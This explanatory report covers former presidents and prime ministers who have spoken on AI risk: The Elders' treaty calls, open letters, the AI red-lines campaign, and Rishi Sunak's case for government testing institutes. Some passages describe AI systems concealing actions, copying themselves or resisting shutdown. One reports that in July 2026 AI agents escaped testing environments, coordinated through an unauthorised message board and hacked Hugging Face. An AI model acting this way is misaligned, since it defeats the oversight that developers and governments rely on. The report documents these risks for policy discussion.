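# Former heads of state and government who have spoken out on AI risk

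## Who the former leaders are and what influence they have

Since 2023, several former presidents and prime ministers have spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments should do. Some speak jointly, most often through The Elders, a group of former leaders and other senior public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. Rishi Sunak and Tony Blair, former prime ministers of the United Kingdom, and Barack Obama, the former president of the United States, speak for themselves. None of them has authority over the companies that build AI, so any influence they have depends on persuading people who do.

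### Who counts

A former leader is someone who has served as head of state (such as a president) or head of government (such as a prime minister) and no longer does. Obama held both offices, as every US president does, but Mary Robinson was only head of state, because Ireland has a separate prime minister who runs the government. Sitting leaders do not count, which rules out Andy Burnham, the current British prime minister, although he gave a stark warning about AI in November 2026. Monarchs and former ministers do not count either.

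Ban Ki-moon, a former Secretary-General of the United Nations, never led a state or a government, but he was deputy chair of The Elders when they issued their first statement on AI, and he signed it. Four of the group's current members never led a country either, but they have a say in what it does about AI. The Elders describe them as a former education minister of Mozambique (Graça Machel), a Pakistani lawyer (Hina Jilani), a Congolese gynaecologist (Denis Mukwege) and a former UN human rights chief (Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein).

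Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, is a former head of government, but he does not appear in the table because he has not yet taken a prominent position on AI risk since leaving office. When he left Parliament in September 2026, he said he would turn to international affairs, and he named technology alongside defence, security and trade, as Ventura reported in *Former U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer Steps Down From Parliament* (2026).

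| Name | Office | Years in office | Body or post through which they speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia | 2010–2018 | The Elders (chair since 2024) |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland | 1990–1997 | The Elders (chair 2018–2024) |
| Gro Harlem Brundtland | Prime Minister of Norway | 1981, 1986–1989, 1990–1996 | The Elders |
| Helen Clark | Prime Minister of New Zealand | 1999–2008 | The Elders |
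| Elbegdorj Tsakhia | Prime Minister, later President, of Mongolia | 1998 and 2004–2006; 2009–2017 | The Elders |
| Ellen Johnson Sirleaf | President of Liberia | 2006–2018 | The Elders |
| Ernesto Zedillo | President of Mexico | 1994–2000 | The Elders |
| Ricardo Lagos | President of Chile | 2000–2006 | The Elders (now emeritus) |
| Ban Ki-moon | UN Secretary-General | 2007–2016 | The Elders (emeritus since 2025) |
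| Rishi Sunak | Prime Minister of the United Kingdom | 2022–2024 | Articles and speeches; adviser to Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic from 2025 |
| Tony Blair | Prime Minister of the United Kingdom | 1997–2007 | Tony Blair Institute (executive chairman) |
| Barack Obama | President of the United States | 2009–2017 | Interviews and speeches |

### The risks they mean

These former leaders' statements on AI risk cover a wide range of dangers. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, the group's page on the subject, lists deadlier warfare, misinformation, mass unemployment, and nuclear and biological weapons built or used with AI's help. These dangers arise in different ways, and a remedy for one may not address another.

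Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. A criminal gang might use a model to search a hospital's network for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. The model does what its users want, and the danger depends on who they are and how much it adds to their skills.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, conceal what it is doing, or run in so many places at once that no one can shut it down. Governments have begun to worry in particular about AI taking over the design of its own successors while people check less and less of the work.

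People lose jobs when employers use AI for work they used to pay people to do. The effects depend largely on how fast this happens, because workers need time to find new occupations, and on who receives the income the machines produce.

Disinformation is false material that someone spreads to deceive people. AI makes convincing text, voices and video easy to fake, so a politician caught on a real recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

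Military uses of AI range from software that suggests targets to weapons that choose and attack them without a person's decision. Some military systems also use ordinary commercial models. In their first statement on AI, The Elders named an accidental nuclear launch among the catastrophes that uncontrolled AI could make more likely.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are well behind those of 2026. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual work. Companies are still trying to build it, so rules about superintelligence, unlike rules for frontier models, do not cover products sold today.

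### What a former leader has and lacks

A former leader cannot pass a law, spend public money or order an inspection of a company, and can only ask those in office to do so. Burnham, as the sitting prime minister, was able to act on the same day he gave his warning. He set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, promised to pass a cyber security bill and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

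The most obvious thing former leaders keep after leaving office is access to governments. The Elders call their use of it private diplomacy. Their history of the group lists talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow in 2015 and with Xi Jinping in China in 2019, and two members, Santos and Zedillo, met the UN Secretary-General in New York in December 2025. Few retired politicians could arrange all of these meetings. But the talks with Putin and Xi were about subjects other than AI, and a meeting is evidence only of access. Because the advice is private, outsiders can rarely tell whether it changed what a government did.

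Former leaders can also bring together people who would not otherwise put their names to the same page. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a call to action that Austin (2026), in *Mandela's Legacy in Action*, dates to 27 March 2026, carries the names of five former leaders: Santos, Brundtland, Clark, Elbegdorj and Robinson. Eleven other people signed with them, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. An open letter in 2024 had drawn more than 150 signatories from nearly 60 countries, according to The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*

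Public attention is harder to measure. The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) counts about 5,800 media mentions in 2025, 11 opinion articles and a "combined reach" of 12.9 billion. The reach figure exceeds the world's population, so it must count the same people repeatedly. Coverage peaked in August because Robinson and Clark visited the closed border crossing at Rafah, next to Gaza, and in November because of the UN climate summit in Brazil. Neither event had anything to do with AI. The figures are evidence that journalists will quote these people, but not that anyone listens to them on AI.

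Former leaders no longer face voters, so they are free to talk about dangers beyond the next election, but it also means voters can't remove them for being wrong.

### The Elders

The businessman Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel came up with the idea for the group, thinking of how elders act as advisers in traditional societies. According to The Elders, Branson and Gabriel took the idea to Mandela. He launched the group on 18 July 2007, his 89th birthday. Its founding members included Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, the former US president Jimmy Carter, Machel and Robinson.

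Members of The Elders may not hold public office and must be independent of any national government or other vested interest. The group also says that a member should have earned international trust and a reputation for inclusive leadership. Aung San Suu Kyi, the Burmese opposition leader, gave up her place as an honorary Elder when she took up a seat in parliament in 2012, and the group cited its ban on holding public office when announcing her departure.

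The members of The Elders are the trustees of the charity behind the group, and they choose new members themselves, seeking a balance of regions and of men and women. Each year the longest-serving third of the trustees retire, though the board may reappoint them. At the end of 2025 there were eleven members, seven of them former leaders. Santos, who holds the Nobel Peace Prize, has been chair since November 2024. The Elders' short biography *Juan Manuel Santos* (2025) credits him with the negotiations that ended Colombia's 52-year conflict with the FARC guerrillas.

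The organisation is small, with an income of £3.6 million in 2025. This paid for a London secretariat that does policy research, arranges travel and handles the press. The same money and staff must also cover climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and armed conflict. The board decided only in October 2025 to make AI a separate programme, the group's fifth. A private charity, the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, supports the work.

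Alistair Fernie, the chief executive of The Elders, wrote in the group's annual review that he often heard two comments during 2025: that the group's approach to influencing leaders fails with those who have no respect for wisdom or moral authority, and that the world needs its moral voice more than ever. He saw some truth in both. The first describes a serious difficulty for a group that relies mainly on persuasion, especially on AI, where it has to reach company executives as well as governments.

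### The Tony Blair Institute

Blair has a much larger organisation behind him, the Tony Blair Institute, a not-for-profit he set up in 2016 that advises governments and publishes policy reports. Its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) give an average of 786 employees, a presence in more than 40 countries and 122 active projects. Turnover was $161.3 million, up from $145.3 million in 2023 and more than thirty times the income of The Elders. By September 2026 the institute was advising more than 45 governments, according to *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026), an investigation into its corporate membership scheme. The institute denies any impropriety.

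The money allows the Tony Blair Institute to have teams working alongside ministers and officials on strategy and on getting policies carried out, whereas an Elder visits a president and leaves. The institute says that more than nine in ten of its projects involve technology. Two other former prime ministers, Matteo Renzi of Italy and Sanna Marin of Finland, serve as its strategic counsellors. It planned 21 events for the Labour Party's conference in September 2026, and Amin and Geoghegan counted some 14 ministers due to speak at them. Its publications also reach officials by other routes. The Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a profile for readers in South-East Asia, features a February 2026 paper on how far countries can control the AI they depend on.

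Eleven trustees set the direction of The Elders, while Blair controls his institute as its executive chairman and the only member of the company behind it. He takes no pay and gives it most of his working time. The institute's position on AI is therefore probably close to his own, though its large staff will produce papers he did not write. Sunak and Obama have no comparable staff working on AI policy, and their influence depends more on what they say and whom they know.

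### Why the statements begin in 2023

Before 2023, AI was a side issue for these former leaders. In 2020, Ban and Robinson helped unveil the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, and spoke of "disruptive new technologies" as well as nuclear weapons and climate change. But the five-year strategy that the board of The Elders approved in 2022 named climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons as the existential threats (threats to humanity's survival) to work on, and included no programme on AI.

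The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, so millions of people could see for themselves what the technology did. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders cited it in their own first statement soon afterwards. Because the alarm came from the industry, a retired politician with no technical training could now repeat it without seeming to have made it up. Sunak was still in office when he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His statements as a former leader date from after July 2024.

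The systems have changed a great deal since then. As of December 2026, frontier models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for controlling them are still imperfect.

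The Elders and those who signed joint appeals want binding international rules on AI. Sunak wants governments to test the strongest models for dangerous abilities, but has opposed broad new laws. Blair and Obama see AI mainly as an economic and political upheaval, but differ on how far governments should steer it.

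## The Elders and the joint appeals for binding international rules

The Elders issued their first statement on AI on 30 or 31 May 2023, at the end of a board meeting in Seoul. Robinson later dated it to May, and it refers to the Center for AI Safety's warning, which was published on 30 May. Zedillo wrote in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul* that the threat of uncontrolled AI had become much more prominent since the group last met, in October 2022. Eleven members, seven of them former leaders, signed the statement, which asked for a treaty to create an international AI safety agency. Other former leaders had already warned about AI. The Center for AI Safety lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, among those who signed its warning.

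### Why they wanted stricter rules than the internet had

In the internet's early decades, governments mostly let companies build what they liked and wrote rules after harm appeared. The Elders thought this approach was unfit for AI. They considered the possible consequences too catastrophic for the industry to regulate itself, and they were alarmed that heads of AI companies admitted to creating systems that nobody fully understood.

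The Elders' argument is strongest for harm that nobody can repair. A government can fine a social network for leaking data and make it change its practices, but it can't recall an engineered virus. For the threats to equal treatment that they also mentioned, correcting mistakes as they appear is a more reasonable policy, although some people would be harmed in the meantime.

The Elders took the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Under the treaty, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The Elders likewise wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. An AI agency would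 therefore probably have to monitor the large data centres where companies train models.

### The treaty route and how long it takes

The Elders encouraged "a country or group of countries" to start the process at the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly would ask the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that it elects, to draft a treaty setting up the agency. Governments would then negotiate and adopt a final text. Each country would decide whether to join, and the treaty would take effect once enough had joined.

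The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and other grave crimes, came into being this way. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago raised the idea of an international court for drug trafficking, and in December the Assembly asked the commission to take up the subject. The commission completed a draft in 1994. Governments reworked it in a preparatory committee and adopted the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, in 1998, according to the United Nations. The treaty took effect in July 2002, twelve and a half years after the Assembly's request. In an earlier attempt, the commission had found such a court possible and desirable, and a separate committee drafted a statute in 1951 and revised it in 1953. But the Assembly put the draft aside until it could agree on a definition of aggression, according to JURIST's *The Rome Statute*.

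If a state requested an AI agency now, in December 2026, the same pace would bring a draft in 2031, a treaty in 2035 and a working agency in 2039. Fear can speed up the process. After the first reports of atrocities in the former Yugoslavia, the Assembly pressed for a draft as a priority and the commission finished it quickly, but negotiation and ratification took another eight years. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, so a treaty that names particular abilities or tests could be out of date before it takes effect. A treaty that creates an agency and lets it update the rules would stay useful for longer, and The Elders asked for an agency.

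No state is known to have made the request, but a vote on 25 November 2026 gives some idea of how it might be received. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution that would confirm the UN as a place for governments to talk about civilian AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A treaty with inspectors will be harder to agree on, given how evenly governments divided over a text about discussion.

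Even a treaty in force can't protect its institutions from a great power that opposes them. In November 2026 The Elders defended the International Criminal Court against US sanctions, which they called "an unprecedented attack on the international rule of law" in *Defend the International Criminal Court or give a green light*.

### The 2024 open letter

On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter to world leaders on four threats: the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Little of it is about AI. The signatories wrote that nobody yet knew how significant its risks would be, and asked governments to "start to build the global governance needed". They didn't mention the treaty or the agency, though for pandemics they asked for a specific treaty that governments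 were already negotiating.

At least eleven former heads of state or government signed the letter. Seven were members of The Elders at the time, and Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil, was a retired member. Signatories from outside the group included Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom, Julia Gillard of Australia and Óscar Arias of Costa Rica (The Elders, 2024).

The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* had 2,672 signatures in September 2026, far fewer than the 31,810 on the institute's 2023 letter asking companies to pause the training of the largest models. Few people seem to sign a general plea for wiser leadership. The count also doesn't measure support for AI rules, because someone could sign out of concern for the climate alone.

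### Robinson and Ban in their own names

Robinson has said more about AI than any other Elder. In 2023 she compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. After governments and companies met at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, she welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China but complained that the commitments were still voluntary. In a statement published by The Elders, she asked for "binding, globally agreed regulations" and repeated the call for an international safety body. She also praised two laws made without any treaty, the European Union's AI Act and a Californian bill, SB 1047. (California's governor vetoed the bill that September.)

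By September 2026, Robinson was arguing that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. She made this argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), written with Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors check that states destroy their chemical weapons.

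Ban has said much less about AI and has expressed his position mainly by signing joint statements. His comment on the 2024 letter, as The National quoted it, was about existential threats and the need for "decisive cooperation between nations", and did not single out AI. Santos used his own comment on the letter to argue for net zero emissions.

### A wider agenda, and a return to the original fear

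By the autumn of 2024, the group's statements no longer proposed a treaty. In a statement on 21 October, after a UN summit, The Elders (2024) still called AI an existential threat and still wanted enforceable regulation. But they now backed the international scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that governments had just accepted at the summit. They also endorsed a "connecting role" for the UN, which would harmonise the efforts of others. These aims were modest, and governments have since set up both the panel and the dialogue.

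The call to action of 27 March 2026, which five of the group's former leaders signed with outside experts, went further than the original request. The signatories called three excuses for not regulating AI misleading: that the technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They gave no arguments against these excuses. The excuse about speed is the easiest to answer, because a law can require companies to test their models without specifying the technology inside. The excuse about competition is harder to answer, because a government that fears losing an arms race may think it is protecting its citizens by refusing to slow down.

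The Elders and their co-signatories named three areas for urgent action. On peace and security, they objected that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that these systems were already enabling violations of international law. On the rule of law and human rights, they pointed to mass surveillance, discrimination and political misinformation. On the environment, they cited the large amounts of electricity and water that data centres use.

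In 2023 the group wanted a new agency to prevent catastrophes. In March 2026 the signatories wanted AI safety "broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact", but they didn't mention a treaty, a new agency, a ban on superintelligence or loss of control. The broader agenda is attractive because voters can already see the problems of surveillance and data centres' heavy water use, and because researchers who distrust talk of extinction can sign alongside those who fear it. But a government can't tell from it what to do first, and Sunak has argued that a broad agenda loses support.

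The omission of loss of control soon looked like a mistake. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

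The Elders returned to their first concern on 21 September 2026, with a set of principles for leaders. They accused governments of failing to protect their peoples from "the existential and other threats" of AI, and wrote that AI must never control humans. In 2023 they had been open to any country taking the first step, but now they wrote that the United States and China "must take the lead" in starting negotiations on common safety standards. This is more realistic about where the power lies, since the leading companies are in those two countries, but it also gives either country a veto.

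The principles also demand that leaders not depend on the AI industry for advice, infrastructure or campaign support while trying to govern it, that they break up concentrated power where it has grown too large, and that they reject weapons that select their own targets.

The Elders wrote in the same document that the goal of cooperation is "not to slow progress". Two months earlier, Santos and another Elder, Denis Mukwege, had signed a declaration at the Vatican asking governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) records that the Vatican signatories also wanted a treaty against reckless uses of AI in nuclear command, and no fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a slowdown could be a means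 to safety without being the goal, but a minister who read both might reasonably be unsure whether Santos wants companies to slow down.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 a coalition of research and policy groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. The organisers give examples that would prohibit either uses of AI, such as letting a system decide on a nuclear launch, or behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human permission.

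Leaving the list open helped attract signatures, because people could sign if they wanted limits on self-copying systems but cared little about autonomous weapons. But it postpones the hardest part of the negotiation. Although nearly everyone opposes AI that helps build biological weapons, negotiators would have to decide what test result shows that a model does so, and who runs the test.

The official list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes four former heads of state or government: Santos, Robinson, Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru, and Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy. Some reports give a higher number because they misread the launch announcement. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) counted "9 former heads of state or ministers", a total that includes a former education minister. Blog Watch's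 *AI red lines* reported this as nine former heads of state. The organisers' combined total has since risen to eleven.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". They don't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would measure the public's consent.

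Robinson is the only former leader the institute names in its announcement. In a comment for *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), she wrote that AI offers extraordinary promise for human rights and the planet, but the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". The statement had 134,015 signatures by September 2026, about fifty times as many as the 2024 letter. The statement makes a single demand in about thirty words, which may explain part of the difference.

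Stuart Russell, who also signed, responded to the charge that this is a ban by calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. His description is milder than the text he signed, which also requires public consent and would amount to a ban for any company that wanted to build superintelligence now. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents thought developers should wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

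### How far governments have come

Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December 2026 and showed no sign of doing so before the end of the month. The organisers had also set an easier target for that date, either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching negotiations, but neither has appeared.

Yet many governments have come to share the concern. The Center on International Cooperation reported that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared reports of incidents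 and perhaps a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. These proposals are close to what The Elders wanted in 2023. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, explicitly called for international red lines.

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

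Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the organisers' examples of a red line, ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left it unclear whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Three days later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to create a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would be late 2027, well after the Red Lines deadline.

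Some narrower limits exist, though none is a global agreement with inspectors. The European Union bans certain uses of AI, and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and they now have a limited arrangement on AI incidents.

### Enforcement, rivalry and the price of a signature

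Critics doubt that anyone could enforce such an agreement. The Red Lines organisers respond that a treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent body modelled on the IAEA would check compliance. They point out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This is a good precedent for inspection. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is less helpful because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. AI resembles biology more than chemistry here because much of the dangerous work looks like ordinary research and there is no stockpile to count.

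Rivalry between the United States and China is the more serious obstacle. The signatories reply that enemies can still share an interest in avoiding disaster, and they point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties agreed during the Cold War. The Elders add that some AI companies are asking for stronger rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

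The Red Lines organisers also suggest that smaller states could go ahead alone, as they did with landmines, but this would achieve less for AI. A landmine ban protects people wherever governments honour it, while an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build most frontier models. A bloc of other states could still put some pressure on those companies by refusing to buy models that break the rules. The Cold War precedents are better evidence that rivals can agree, but both sides wanted a treaty then, and the United States now says publicly that it doesn't want one.

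Signing an appeal commits the signatory to almost nothing, and such letters have a poor record. No major AI company heeded the 2023 call for a pause, and Elon Musk, its most prominent signatory, was founding an AI company at the time, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the Red Lines call, and OpenAI went on building stronger models. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, didn't expect company heads to sign the superintelligence statement. He told CBS News that they feel too much pressure from competitors to stop, and that the aim is to stigmatise the race until the US government steps in. His colleague Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN a year later but said the urgency required practical solutions.

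The Red Lines organisers have held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. This work is slow but can lead to a treaty text, and it is where the former leaders' access to governments could help most. So far, the support from former leaders has come from a small group. Robinson signed the first Elders statement, the 2024 letter, the Red Lines call, the superintelligence statement and the March 2026 declaration, and Santos signed all but the superintelligence statement.

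## Rishi Sunak: government testing of the strongest models, with few new laws

Rishi Sunak formed his views on AI while he was prime minister. On 24 May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, met him in Downing Street. Sunak described the meeting to Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons. The three men told him that their systems were improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with new risks while in office. The next day Sunak told his staff that they needed to bring people together.

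The summit took place in early November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. Sunak invited companies as well as governments because companies were building AI, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments had built. The United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a joint declaration.

Sunak considers a different agreement the most important result. Under it, governments would set up institutes with the skill to examine frontier models, and companies would let the institutes test them before release for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that year, and the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The companies' promise was voluntary, and Sunak passed no law to back it.

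### Testers who are not regulators

Sunak argues that companies can't be relied on to assess their own models. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favor, so he wants the testers to work for democratic institutions that answer to citizens.

He also has a practical reason for linking the testers to government. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what works and what hostile groups are trying. Much of that is secret and unknown to private testers, but a public institute can ask the security and defence services.

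The AI Security Institute is a technical body with no power to punish anyone, and Sunak thinks this is why companies trusted it with their models. They were dealing with people at their own technical level who were not, as he put it, using the work "as a stick to beat them". He also set it up slightly apart from the rest of government so it could keep pace with the companies. His argument about trust is reasonable, since a company that expects a fine will probably show an inspector as little as the law allows. But the institute can't make a company hand over a model or stop the release of one that fails.

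Sunak hoped that many countries would create such institutes and accept each other's results. Smith compared this to aviation, where a manufacturer has a new aircraft certified in one country and others recognise the certificate. Without a similar system, an AI company would have to repeat the process in every country, and might sell different versions of a model in different places. But aviation authorities work to agreed standards, and governments have not yet agreed on what makes an AI model dangerous. Sunak also noted that the institutes are developing at different speeds and with different resources, so a government would be taking a risk if it relied on the weakest of them.

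He also wants China in the talks. He said it would have been easier to leave China out of the Bletchley summit, but it is the other superpower developing the technology, and its leaders have reason to fear the same accidents and attacks. He first discussed the invitation with President Joe Biden's administration, and he held separate sessions for a smaller group of like-minded countries. In May 2026 he welcomed the prospect of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussing AI, though he said it was too early to tell whether anything would come of it.

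### Why he wants a narrow agenda

Sunak wants a much narrower agenda than the one The Elders and their co-signatories set out in March 2026. He told Smith that a focus on national security can keep cross-party support, but that people tend to divide along political lines over social questions. He suspects that some campaigners used the safety agenda to press other complaints about technology, and that this helped provoke the reaction at the Paris summit in early 2025, where the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration.

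This explains only part of what happened in Paris. By Sunak's own account, the new US administration thought that anything resembling a safety concern would hold back growth, so it might have rejected a narrow agenda too. Later events support him better, because when a model that posed a clear security threat appeared in 2026, the same administration took an interest in who could use it.

Sunak also argues that safety and growth do not conflict. He said that company staff who attack their own models to find weaknesses often learn things that help their colleagues build the next model. He warned that a very serious incident would lead to an overreaction and cumbersome regulation. He cites the European Union as having already regulated too heavily. Its AI Act runs to hundreds of pages, and Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, has criticized it.

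### What the Mythos model changed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Smith explained that the model could examine a program's source code, or reconstruct the code from the finished program, and find unfixed bugs that an attacker could use to break in. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected users, including the US government, after persuasion from the White House. Sunak defended the restriction because it gave defenders time to repair their systems before criminals and hostile states could use the same tool. That advantage lasts only until another company releases an equally capable model.

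Sunak was more worried about smaller financial institutions and utilities than about large banks, which have big budgets and sophisticated IT departments. A successful attack on a water company could disrupt a whole region, and such organisations are not used to investing in the best defences. He was particularly concerned about state-backed attacks, and named North Korea, Russia and "elements in China". AI makes such attacks cheaper and easier to automate.

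No US law required Anthropic to show Mythos to anyone. Smith doubted that governments could keep relying on companies' goodwill and on one government noticing a danger in time. Sunak agreed that the "ad hoc approach" probably couldn't continue. He said that, as a bare minimum, companies above a certain threshold should submit their models to a credible, independent expert body, preferably one linked to government. Nobody had yet specified where the threshold should lie, who should get early access to a restricted model, or who should decide.

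This goes further than he did in office, but he has not called for a legal duty to submit models. He spoke of guidelines, guardrails and a framework, and left the details to "the political process". In the same conversation he was pleased to have passed no new AI regulation as prime minister, which is hard to reconcile with his proposal. A threshold is of little use if a company above it can decline to take part, so the proposal would need a law or something with similar force, such as a rule that governments buy only models that an institute has tested.

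The threshold would also be hard to set. A government could base it on the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. It could base the threshold on the abilities themselves, but then someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the rules require testing it. Sunak accepts that no threshold will be perfect and that the rules will have to change as the technology does.

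### The September 2026 test of the voluntary system

Anthropic submitted the original Mythos to the AI Security Institute for evaluation, according to *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), an interview for the parliamentary magazine The House. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that the company had released the next version without British testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had declined to submit the model and that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. This was awkward for Sunak, who advises Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that he had any part in the decision.

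Two weeks later, the White House wanted US officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute did, "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By then Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House's request became public after the release of Mythos 5.1, so it may or may not explain why Anthropic declined the first time.

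On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this and that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

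The episode shows two weaknesses. A company can decline to have its model tested, which a British law could fix by requiring a test before a model can be sold in Britain. The companies also answer to the US government. If that government told a company to keep a model from foreign testers, a British law could block the model's sale in Britain but could not give the testers access to it.

Sunak had described the second weakness in May. Many European governments trust American technology companies, he told Smith, but fear that a US government will use their dependence as leverage. He advised middle-sized countries to give up on complete independence and make themselves indispensable at some point in the supply chain. The AI Security Institute could help Britain do this. Stan reported that Bloomberg had described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Its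 testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. If the companies and Washington find its results useful, they have a reason to keep sharing models. But US officials can also build up their own testing, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have already agreed to American pre-release reviews.

### The institute's own warning

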